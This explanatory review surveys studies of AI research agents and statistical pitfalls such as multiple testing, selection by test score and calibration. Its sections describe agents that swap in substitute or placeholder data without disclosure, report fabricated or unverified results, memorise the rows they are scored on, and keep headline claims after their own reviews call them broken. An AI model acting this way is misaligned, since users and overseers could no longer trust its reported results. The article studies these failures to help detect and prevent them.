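Eulig calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and found it in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. He labelled all the runs himself and says they show that the error exists, not how common it is. *EurekaBench* (2026) also reports, across a wider set of problems, that agents that predict well often rely on untested assumptions and mistake a better score for an understanding of the mechanism.

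#### A check too weak to fail

The tree-search project tested its method on FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. The new method and the baseline both had a catastrophe rate of 0.0, so the game was too easy to tell them apart. Running the baseline first would have shown that there was no room for improvement, and the agent could have picked a harder game before building anything.

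Agents also settle for checking that their code runs. In *ORCA* (2026), they had to translate data-science code without changing what it did. The obvious check is to run both versions on the same data and compare the outputs. In 73 of the 74 project-level tasks that Claude Code failed, it ran only its own translation. In the other, it ran both versions but never compared them. The agent with the empty replay store made a similar mistake when it treated a job launch as a sign of progress.

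The checking software can itself be faulty. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a report on experiments with AI code review, describes a program that was supposed to detect failed runs. It looked for second-round failures under first-round filenames, so it passed 16 runs as clean that had failed after reaching a usage limit. Testing the checker on a run known to be broken would reveal this kind of fault, though a baseline run would not.

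#### A null result read as support

A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent in Eulig's study claimed that its measure separated muons from electrons almost completely at 10 metres. When he recalculated the result from the agent's data, the measure ranked a random event of one type above a random event of the other 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He counts this run as an ordinary failure, separate from the seven cases above, because the result itself did not hold.

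Another case shows what a second seed can add. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent argued that a muon's long track spreads its photons more widely in time than an electron's shower does. Its data supported this at 10 and 20 metres but showed the opposite at 25 metres. The agent reported the reversal, attributed it to photon scattering and still called its measure "a robust indicator".

The reversal was probably chance. When Eulig pooled the data from many runs, muons again had the wider spread at 25 metres, so the agent had invented a physical explanation for noise. Its supporting evidence at 10 metres was just as weak, because the pooled spreads there are almost equal and the sign of the difference flipped in 10 of 25 single runs. If each run has a 40% chance of showing the opposite sign, two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so a second seed would have exposed the problem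 about half the time. With five seeds, the chance of at least one disagreement rises to about 91%.

The agents could run only six simulations, enough for two particles at three distances. This agent had instructions to cover all three distances, so it had no simulations left for a repeat. It could still have split the 50 events in each run in half and checked whether both halves gave the same result.

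Eulig proposes a test that needs no extra seeds. The tester turns the agent's explanation into a prediction, such as "muons have the wider spread at every distance", and checks it under conditions the agent did not use to support the claim. This test exposed four of his seven cases, and recalculating with the fixed time window exposed the other three. But he designed both tests after he identified the cases, so their success rate on new ones is unknown. An explanation that passes may still be wrong.

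### Results that agents collect and don't use

These tests help only if the agent acts on the results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight research settings, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one setting, a simulated laboratory, the agent identifies the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, doing flame tests and watching for solids to form. The sample is limited, so a wasted test leaves less of it for other tests. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, each run in two scaffolds.

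To study how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the run logs. The labels marked where an agent stated a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence or changed its mind, and how these steps were connected. On 25 logs, the model's labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of run logs |
|---|---|
| Agent gathers a result and continues without using it | 68% |
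| Agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| Agent states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| Agent revises a belief because a result contradicts it | 26% |
| Agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer, but guessed without consulting it. Another proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the molecule anyway.

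The percentages sound worse than they are. They count logs, so a long run with one unused result counts toward the 68%. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflow tasks, in 82% of logs, yet the best agents scored close to perfect on the simpler versions of those tasks. Ignoring a result evidently does little harm when the procedure is standard, and an agent whose first belief is correct has no reason to change it. Ignoring evidence matters more when the agent has to work out something hidden. Agents did this in 60% of logs from such tasks, and even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule problems.

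Logs also show only the changes of mind that an agent writes down. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work never revised a belief it had stated, but agents did when a protocol required them to link every change of belief to a piece of evidence. Agents in other studies may therefore have revised some beliefs without writing that down.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing agents' conclusions with a known answer. The agents ran experiments to diagnose a hidden fault. In 91% of sessions, they saw at least one result that distinguished the true cause from an alternative, but they reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. They ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing such a result, so they usually had time to follow up on it. They were also poor at looking for such evidence. Of the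 experiments they chose, 24.1% could distinguish the competing causes, compared with 19.2% of randomly chosen experiments.

Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue, but this did not easily fix the problem. One or two steps were enough to improve results in the routine tasks. In planning chemical syntheses and identifying unknown ions or molecules, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The choice of scaffold accounted for just 1.5% of the variation in success that the researchers' statistical model explained. They conclude that developers will probably have to train the models differently. But both scaffolds were simple loops, and neither forced the agent to run a baseline or repeat a test, so the result is little evidence of whether such checks would help.

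### Errors that agents caught

The evaluation agent in Trehan and Chopra's pipeline caught several of the failures described above. It noticed that the tree-search project no longer contained a tree search and called the method's name "a misnomer". It pointed out that two perfect scores on FrozenLake left the hypothesis untested. In the world-model project, it rated the implementation's fidelity as "Low", cited the 95% gap in the baseline and called for a complete rebuild. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognise a broken experiment when its job was to look for one, but these verdicts came after the experiments had used up their computing time.

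Other agents found errors without a separate evaluator. In the six-day TabPFN run, the agent checked a flattering reversal and found a mistake in its own statistics. In Eulig's study, all five Claude Opus 4.6 agents that received the right measure noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where there were too few photons.

He also gave five agents the false background information that electrons produce a larger share of early light. All five checked this against their data and rejected it. But one of them then chose a different measure and defended it with a claim it had checked less carefully, that muon light has a natural spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. Its own table showed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

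Requiring agents to write a section on what could be wrong had mixed effects. None of the five Claude Opus 4.6 agents given this requirement defended a mechanism that its data contradicted, compared with three of five under the open question. However, four of the five agents given the requirement had stopped using timing measures, mostly in favour of simply counting photons, so they had fewer explanations to get wrong. Both Gemini agents that received the same instructions still defended a mechanism that their data contradicted.

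Agents may also find it harder to reject a false claim when it is famous. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) places agents in invented universes where familiar laws are slightly different, such as one where gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. According to the paper, prior knowledge helps the search when it is right and pulls agents towards the wrong answer when the data contradict it.

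## Do agents report only their best results?

Agents often favour results that look good, although the software around the model sometimes selects them. Selective reporting means running many trials and reporting the favourable ones without disclosing the others. Even a true number is misleading when the reader doesn't know how many others it was picked from.

### How selection inflates a result

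A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a useless method gives a significant result in about one test in 20. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of a useless method, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A paper that reports only the test that passed looks the same as one for which only that test was run. Readers can correct for multiple tests only if they know how many were run. For 20 tests, they can require a p-value below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%.

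Selection inflates scores in the same way. The best of ten equally good, noisy runs scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. In the invented classifier project, where single runs vary by about 0.35 points, that adds half a point without any real improvement. The best of thirty useless variants, each trained once, would score about 81.8, although all of them have a true accuracy of 81.1. Averaging five runs per variant helps, but the best of the thirty averages would still be about 0.3 points too high.

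Trying thirty variants is only a problem when someone uses the same noisy measurement both to choose the winner and to report how good it is, because luck then inflates the winner's score. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between variants on a validation set, then score the winner once on a separate test set. The luck that helped the winner on the validation set doesn't carry over to the test score. Rerunning the winner with new seeds also removes much of the inflation.

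### Four controlled tests of two older systems

Luo and colleagues tested for this and three related faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The first was built to assist human researchers, and the second is a successor to Sakana AI's first system. They invented a task in which a program is given a row of coloured shapes and must accept or reject it according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". Nothing about the task existed online, so the systems could not have memorised answers or learned which datasets were popular.

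#### Easy datasets

A researcher can make a method look better than it is by testing it on easy data. Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled the list and asked each system to pick four. The list also gave a best previous score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. The list was in random order, so this didn't favour easy datasets, but it is a poor way to choose a test. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly across five difficulty levels when it saw no previous scores. When it saw previous scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level.

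That preference would make a paper look better, but the reason for it is unclear. The system chose its datasets before it ran any experiments, so it wasn't discarding bad results. It may have taken a high previous score as a sign of a well-established benchmark.

#### Impossible scores

The impossible accuracies that Undark described came from a test in which Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to catch systems that train on test data. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs, so a leak did not cause these accuracies.

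The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data in five runs, either with a small sample of it or with data it had generated itself. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy, but a score on substitute data is no evidence of performance on the supplied dataset. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and gave faster training or prototyping as the reason in its logs. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either.

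#### Favourable metrics

Luo and colleagues also defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. They added errors to the test labels that lowered one measure more than the other, to see whether the systems would report only the higher one.

When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. When the colour measure came first, the system usually reported both. It reported only the shape measure in three of the ten runs in which that measure was higher and in none of those in which it was lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

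The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system was picking metrics to look good, but both made choices without explaining them.

#### Selection by test score

The clearest problem was in how the systems chose between their own experiments. Both run several versions of an experiment, and a model that can see the test scores judges which version to develop further or report.

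Luo and colleagues took five versions from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every score, and had each system choose one. They then reversed the test scores, so the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same version both times. Each system made 200 choices in each condition.

| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, true scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, true scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
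|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the version with the worst training and validation results about half the time. A careful researcher would have wondered why that version did so well on the test.

These percentages show that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates the results in a typical paper. In a real project, the version that does best on validation data usually does well on test data too. The inflation also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose that five versions all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. On average, the best score among them will be about 0.5 points too high on a test set of 10,000 items and nearly 5 points too high on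 a set of 100.

The experiment also measured only which version the system chose, not whether the finished papers mentioned the rejected ones. The scaffold is largely at fault, because no model had to decide to hide anything. Developers could fix much of the problem by withholding the test scores until the system has chosen.

### What a reader can detect

Users of such a system may miss these faults if they read only the paper. In an audit experiment that Luo and colleagues ran with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the auditor caught 32% of cases of selection by test score from the paper alone, and 67% when it also had the logs and code. The added material also raised its accuracy on data leaks from 45.5% to 80%. Luo and colleagues had to plant those leaks by hand, so the result may not apply to leaks that arise naturally.

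Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects for selecting by test score. If one project in ten had this fault, only about 22% of the projects it flagged would actually have it. The logs help a great deal, but a flag from this auditor would be a reason to look closer and wouldn't prove the fault.

The systems' developers did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called them "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*. He added that current systems carry plenty of disclaimers saying that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist v2, said his team does not advocate publishing the systems' output "as is".

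These replies leave the checking to the user, who would need the logs and code to do it. Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the study, said the faults took "a lot of sleuthing to track down".

According to NDTV's summary, he also said that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The paper supports the narrower claim that systems sometimes created or substituted datasets without disclosing it. The scores on those datasets could be real measurements, but not of what the experiments were meant to measure.

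### Results without a real experiment

*MLR-Bench* (2025) is a set of 201 open-ended research tasks drawn from workshops at machine-learning conferences. Its abstract reports that coding agents produce "fabricated or invalidated" experimental results in, for example, 80% of cases. This widely quoted figure is not a finding about all 201 tasks, though it is easy to misread as one.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for automated research, reports that the experiments and full research runs mainly used ten selected tasks. In eight of the ten, Claude Code presented unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data. Even if the ten tasks were a random sample, so few would give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true rate.

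"Invalidated" therefore covers more than invented numbers. An agent may write a working program, fail to obtain the real dataset, generate random stand-in data to check that the code runs, and then report the resulting score as if it came from the real data. The program did produce that score, but it isn't evidence for the paper's claim. A reader who has the code can often see this at once from the lines that generate the data.

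Computing a result from placeholder data is a different fault from selective reporting, and disclosing how many trials the agent ran would not fix it. The figure is also from 2025, when agents had far more trouble getting experiments to run, and an agent that can't run an experiment has an obvious reason to use placeholder data.

### Newer agents and data with no effects

Better engineering makes it easier to try many analyses, but it doesn't remove the incentive to report only the best result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time, compared with about 5% expected from an analysis fixed in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 54%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was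 88%.

For comparison, an agent that ran 15 independent tests and reported the best one would find something significant 54% of the time. Reaching 88% would take about 41 tests. The agents may have looked at more than 41 analyses, because analyses of the same dataset tend to overlap and so give fewer independent chances of a significant result.

The request for a compelling finding encourages this behaviour, and an agent given a more neutral request might select its results less. But an agent can also do this unintentionally. If it notices that teenagers show a larger effect than adults and then tests the effect on teenagers in the same data, the p-value will be too low.

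Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this correction wasn't enough, because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

#### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that would be very hard to apply to a human analyst, which is to reset the agent and run it again. It works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with a p-value, *u*.
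2. The researcher draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the agent's code on each one, without the agent.
3. The researcher sorts the samples into those where the analysis gives a p-value of *u* or less and those where it looks worse.
4. The researcher gives samples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and counts how often they choose the same analysis again.

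Let *a*₁ be the share of reruns that choose the analysis when it looks good, and *a*₀ the share when it looks worse. The corrected p-value is:

*u a*₁ / [*u a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀]

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the two shares cancel and the p-value doesn't change. But suppose the original p-value is 0.03, and the agent chooses the analysis in 60% of reruns where the result looks good and 20% of reruns where it looks worse. The corrected p-value is then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant.

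In simulations, this method brought the rate of false positives back to near 5%. It needs many reruns, and it fails if the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice, as it might after a request to "find me something interesting". It also assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on a small sample as on the full data, and more reruns don't help if that assumption is wrong.

The agents behaved inconsistently on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues gave them the data from a well-known study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one analysis throughout. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result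 was significant. An agent's statement that it did not search for a good result is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

#### Gains that shrink on a second look

Agents that search for a better algorithm face the same problem with scores. In *Auto-FL-Research* (2026), a coding agent looked for better ways to train a shared model on data that stays with its separate owners, such as hospitals. Its best run on a breast-cancer dataset was strong, but the chosen settings did not reproduce the same margin with new seeds. The paper reports this, so it isn't a case of selective reporting, but it would have been if the researchers had reported only the best run.

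In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents improved a piece of starting code using one year's data, and their gains were two thirds smaller on a later year's data. Some of that drop may come from changes in the data between the two years, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of selection and over-tuning. Runs also varied so much that telling the agents apart on a single model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. If a developer runs each agent a few times and publishes the best score, that score mostly reflects luck.

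An agent can also avoid the mistake by itself. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to choose training data that would make a model better at following instructions, and it credits two of the agent's decisions for the outcome. The agent first measured the untrained model on all 541 test prompts and got a score of 0.473. Later, one of its trained models seemed to reach 0.52 on fewer prompts, but the improvement disappeared when the agent moved to the full set. On 100 prompts, for instance, a score near 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the supposed gain.

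Agents also differ in what they will do to raise a score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran two frontier agents unsupervised in the same loop on recordings of Quran recitation. One agent kept its method general even when this lowered its score. The other reduced its measured error by any available means, including memorising the rows it was scored on. Each agent behaved the same way in all of its runs. The two older systems didn't train on test data, but that doesn't hold for every newer agent, and a ranking by score alone would favour the agent that memorised the answers.

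A strong model with plenty of freedom doesn't always hide its failures, either. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the six-day runs, although one expert grader thought the results came from "post hoc choices".

### Comparison with human researchers

Human scientists report selectively too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 American psychologists. Among those given an incentive to answer truthfully, about half admitted reporting only the studies that "worked", and about two thirds admitted leaving out some of the outcomes they measured. Fewer than 2% admitted falsifying data.

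That half isn't comparable to the 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, because the survey counted people who had done this at least once in their careers, while the experiment counted single analyses. A psychologist with a 5% chance of reporting selectively in each study would have a 51% chance of doing it at least once in 14 studies. The survey result could therefore reflect a rate per study far below the rate per run in the agent experiment. The survey could also understate the problem, since it relies on people recognising and admitting what they did.

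A fair comparison would give human analysts the same data with no effects, the same request for a compelling finding and the same time to look for one. They might well report false findings too. But an agent can try hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, far more than a person could, and write up the best one while the researcher is away.

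## Do agents miss the flaws in their work, or see them and carry on?

Agents do both, often in the same run. Fei and colleagues had agents review their own finished papers, then had a judge model check both against the agents' files. In 660 of the 800 runs, the agent identified a severe flaw but left its conclusion unchanged. In 502 runs, the agent's review missed a fatal error. Since these counts total 1,162, at least 362 runs had both problems.

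How to improve agents' papers depends on whether the agents notice the flaws. An agent that notices a flaw may only need a rule to correct it before submitting, but that rule won't help an agent that misses the flaw.

### Three explanations

Suppose a bug in the invented classifier project cuts the baseline's accuracy from its usual 81% to 40%. The agent compares easy-first training with this baseline and writes in its abstract that easy-first ordering doubles accuracy.

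The agent may lack the judgment to tell a serious flaw from a minor one in anyone's work. Its review might give the weak baseline no more weight than a complaint about axis labels or a request for more seeds. If so, the agent should review a stranger's paper just as badly, and a fresh copy of the model should review the agent's paper no better than the copy that wrote it.

If the problem is instead poor self-assessment, the agent would reject a stranger's paper over such a baseline but trust its own work too much. It should then overestimate its chances of success, and a reviewer that took no part in the work should catch more of its errors than the agent does.

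The agent may instead notice a flaw, such as a broken baseline, and announce the result anyway because it learned in training that reporting success is rewarded more than honestly reporting failure. In that case, we would expect the flaw to appear somewhere in its log or review, and the agent to admit it when asked directly.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same agent. An agent may also leave a flaw in place because neither its instructions nor its scaffold requires it to go back and fix anything.

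### Eight hundred runs with a self-review

Fei and colleagues call their collection of runs AutoResearchEval. They started from 5,878 scientific papers, dropped those that needed laboratory work or private data, and wrote 100 tasks in seven fields. Each task described what scientists had believed before the paper and what remained unexplained, but left out the paper's method and conclusion. In one task, the agent has to work out whether volcanic ash can bury enough soil carbon to offset the carbon dioxide from the eruption. Seventy tasks are open-ended like this one, and 30 have a numerical target, such as the best published score.

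Eight agents each attempted every task once, with about four hours per run. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran in Claude Code. GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI. In the last stage of each run, the agent reviewed its own report.

To build a list of faults, experts read complete runs without a checklist, noted whatever went wrong and grouped their notes until further reading produced nothing new. They ended up with 45 failure patterns. A judge, Claude Opus 5 working as an agent, then applied the list to all 800 runs. It could open the code and data and rerun short calculations. It found about 16 of the 45 patterns in an average run. These five bear most directly on whether agents see their own flaws:

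| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent identifies a severe flaw in its review and doesn't fix it | 82.5% |
| Agent exaggerates its findings and conceals negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
| Agent's review misses a fatal error | 62.8% |
| Agent acknowledges contrary evidence, then ignores it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
| Agent reviews its work superficially | 39.9% |

The 78.1% covers exaggeration as well as concealment, and some of these agents exaggerated openly. DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a 9.8-fold improvement in an image detector. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so neither version worked. The agent admitted in its summary that both scores were low and called the relative gain "the robust finding". It hid no numbers there, but the headline would still have misled readers.

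#### A forecast against a broken baseline

In one task, the agent had to find out whether a small, interpretable model can forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. It downloaded real energy data and properly split it by time, training on the earlier part and testing on the later part. It compared an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with two simpler additive models. The abstract opened by reporting that the smaller additive model's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

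The LSTM had barely learned anything. Its R², the share of the variation in the load that a model explains, was 0.076. Always guessing the average would score 0, and the agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. If the 22.4% is a reduction in root-mean-square error on the same data, the winning model's R² was about 1 − 0.776² × 0.924, or 0.44, so it may have been poor too.

The agent understood the problem. In its review, it wrote that the central claim rested on a baseline that was "almost certainly broken" and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added, in one line of code, a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. It did neither and left the 22.4% at the top of the abstract.

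In this run, the agent identified the fatal flaw and called it fatal, so a lack of judgment doesn't explain its behavior well. It also wasn't overconfident by the time of the review. A habit of reporting success is a better explanation. But the agent found the flaw after writing the abstract, and its instructions asked for a review at the end of the report, so it may simply have been following them in order.

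Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in a chemistry task, where it predicted how strongly a system prefers one of two mirror-image molecules. It reported an energy difference of 2.0 kcal/mol, compared with exactly zero in a control. In its review, it noted that its sampling setup forced the control to be zero, that single estimates scattered by about 9 kcal/mol, and that one had the wrong sign. It still called the result "robust" in its conclusion, and the task's automatic grader gave it full marks.

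In other runs, the agents missed the flaw. MiniMax M3 estimated how likely a psychology-style experiment was to detect an effect, but its formula included a factor of six that didn't belong. This raised the estimate to 23%, when the standard formula gives roughly 8% to 14%. The agent's review praised this calculation as the paper's strongest contribution and criticized an interpretation the agent had already hedged as its weakest point. The agent did criticize its work, but it picked the wrong part, as the missing-judgment explanation predicts.

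One run doesn't fit the incentive explanation well. The task's score was the average improvement over published results on six sub-problems, and the agent correctly identified in its log the one that was pulling the average down, at −12.1. After one more attempt at it, the agent spent its remaining effort on a sub-problem where it was already beating the published results, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, as much as moving the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have. The agent had decided that the hard sub-problem lacked data, and it may have been right, but an agent optimizing only for its score would have had good reason to keep working on that sub-problem.

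#### How far to trust the 82.5%

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs, and the judge agreed with them on 92.1% of the yes-or-no decisions about whether a pattern was present. Two raters will often agree by chance when most answers are "no", so Fei and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that saw only the transcript and answered in a single call. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.85, after five rounds of refining the definitions.

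Across all patterns, the experts confirmed 85.4% of the judge's positive labels, and the judge found 80.7% of the faults that the experts found. If those averages held for uncorrected flaws, the true rate would be 82.5% × 0.854 / 0.807, or about 87%. So ordinary mistakes by the judge don't necessarily make the 82.5% figure too high.

A bigger worry is that the published prompt told the agent to name the single weakest point in its argument, so nearly every complete run contained a flaw that the agent had identified. The prompt didn't tell the agent to repair anything. However, its template for a separate summary file did include an instruction to hedge the conclusion if the evidence was weak, and an agent that left its headline unqualified despite weak evidence ignored that instruction.

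The judge normally had to write up 25 to 40 problems per run, including at least three about the review stage. If its write-up failed the automatic check, the next attempt had to list at least five more problems than the last. Only six of the 45 patterns belong to the review stage, and two of those hardly ever occurred, so the judge had to fill the review quota mostly from the other four. It was also told not to give credit to an agent that names a defect and then submits the finding unchanged. This is sensible advice, but a judge with this instruction and a quota will probably report that pattern more often than a judge without them.

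The comparison with experts can't reveal this kind of inflation, because the experts worked under the same rubric. Fei and colleagues also place uncorrected flaws among the patterns they treat as less certain. That may be too cautious here, because when a review describes a result as uninterpretable and the abstract announces it, anyone can compare the two sentences. The behaviour is clearly common, though 82.5% could easily be too high for agents whose weakest point was modest.

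### Does the fault lie in the model?

Fei and colleagues trace most of the failures to one missing ability, which they call a metacognitive loop. An agent with this loop would check its claims against its findings, act on any mismatch, and ask whether its method was sound. They conclude that the problem lies in the model rather than in any particular scaffold, because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of model and scaffold.

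The design can't support that conclusion. Fei and colleagues write that running one model in several scaffolds separates the effects of model and scaffold, but their list of combinations shows every model in only one. Six models ran in Claude Code, so the data can show how those models differ within it, but not how any of them would behave in another scaffold.

As Fei and colleagues note, all eight agents also worked through the same stages under the same judge, and no scaffold required the review to change the report. A failure that appears in every combination could come from anything they share.

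In 100 runs of each of the six models in Claude Code, the number with a missed fatal error ranged from 49 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 77 for Qwen3.7-Max, and the number with fabricated results ranged from 3 to 36. The number in which the agent found a severe flaw and left it alone varied less, from 82 to 92. So the models differ a lot in what they notice but hardly at all in whether they act on it. A shared workflow that never sends the agent back would produce this pattern, but similar training at the different companies might too.

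A model that leaves known flaws uncorrected in fewer runs does not necessarily overclaim less. Gemini 3.5 Flash left a known flaw uncorrected in 60 runs, the fewest of any model, but overclaimed in 88, the most.

In the six-day runs by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had repeated rounds of review and revised its papers in response. The papers became more careful but not much better. This isn't a controlled comparison, since those agents had far more time and money and worked on only two questions. Still, the same model acted on criticism when it had another round in which to do so, which makes it hard to believe that it simply lacks the ability.

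A proper test would run one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds, one of which would block the report until the agent had fixed the flaw or withdrawn the claim. Fei and colleagues agree that such a rule might work for flaws the agent has written down. They argue that it can't help an agent that never thinks of a second hypothesis, because there is no written alternative to compare.

That is only partly right. Their own prompt told agents to name at least one other way to frame the question before starting, so instructions can get an agent to state an alternative, but the agent still has to recognise which framing is better. On a task about battery ageing, Qwen3.7-Max read the paper whose method worked, acknowledged that it worked, and then spent the run answering a different question.

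### Can agents judge research quality?

*NeuriCo* reports 180 runs of an open-source research system of the same name, on more than 60 machine-learning ideas, over 20 weeks of a weekly community competition. The system's agents were good at reviewing the literature, gathering data, running experiments and analysing the results, and they reported null results honestly in their statistical analyses. The paper concludes overall that they "execute well, but they cannot judge research quality".

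This favours missing judgment over incentives as the explanation, since an agent determined to report success would not volunteer null results. But the finding concerns the agents' output. The abstract gives no failure rates and no test of whether the agents could tell good research from bad in others' work, so it doesn't show whether they lack judgment in general or only assess their own work poorly.

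The six-day runs come closer to such a test, because the agents received reviews from helpers and outside AI tools. The agents' own final reviews raised many of the experts' objections but gave them no more weight than minor complaints. The reviewer rejected both papers, as the experts did.

Kirgis and colleagues think this may mean that models are better at judging research than producing it. If so, developers could train models on their own verdicts. But the team acknowledges that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. To show judgment, the reviewer would also have to accept some good papers.

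The agents' use of the outside reviews looks more self-serving. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was more lenient than the other tools and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although their other reviewers were far more critical. If the agents simply couldn't rank criticisms, we wouldn't expect both to favour the lenient review, though two cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

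Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagree over whether to blame poor judgment, a lack of creativity or "epistemic lock-in" (committing too early to one belief). Kirgis and colleagues think this is because nobody has settled what these terms mean. But the terms suggest different experiments. An agent that lacks creativity should do well when given a good idea. One that lacks judgment should choose badly even from a list that contains a good idea. If the agent is locked in, a fresh copy with the same evidence but no history should choose differently.

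### Do agents know when they will fail?

Calibration is the match between how confident an agent is of success and how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and puts its chance of success at 80% on each. It is well calibrated if it completes eight, and overconfident by 50 percentage points if it completes three.

An agent's estimates of its chance of success need discrimination as well as calibration to be useful. Discrimination means giving higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. An agent that estimates 30% for every task and completes three out of ten is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its estimates which seven results to throw away.

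*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same 100 repairs to real software. The repairs changed 107 lines on average, and hidden tests decided whether each one worked. For each attempt, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after reading the finished repair, or "patch". In a further condition, the copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

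| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every estimate was far too high, and the estimates were also poor at separating patches that worked from patches that failed. After reading one of each, the GPT reviewer gave the working patch the higher estimate 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, where guessing would score 50%. Estimates made before any code existed did slightly better on this measure for all three models, although with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task was.

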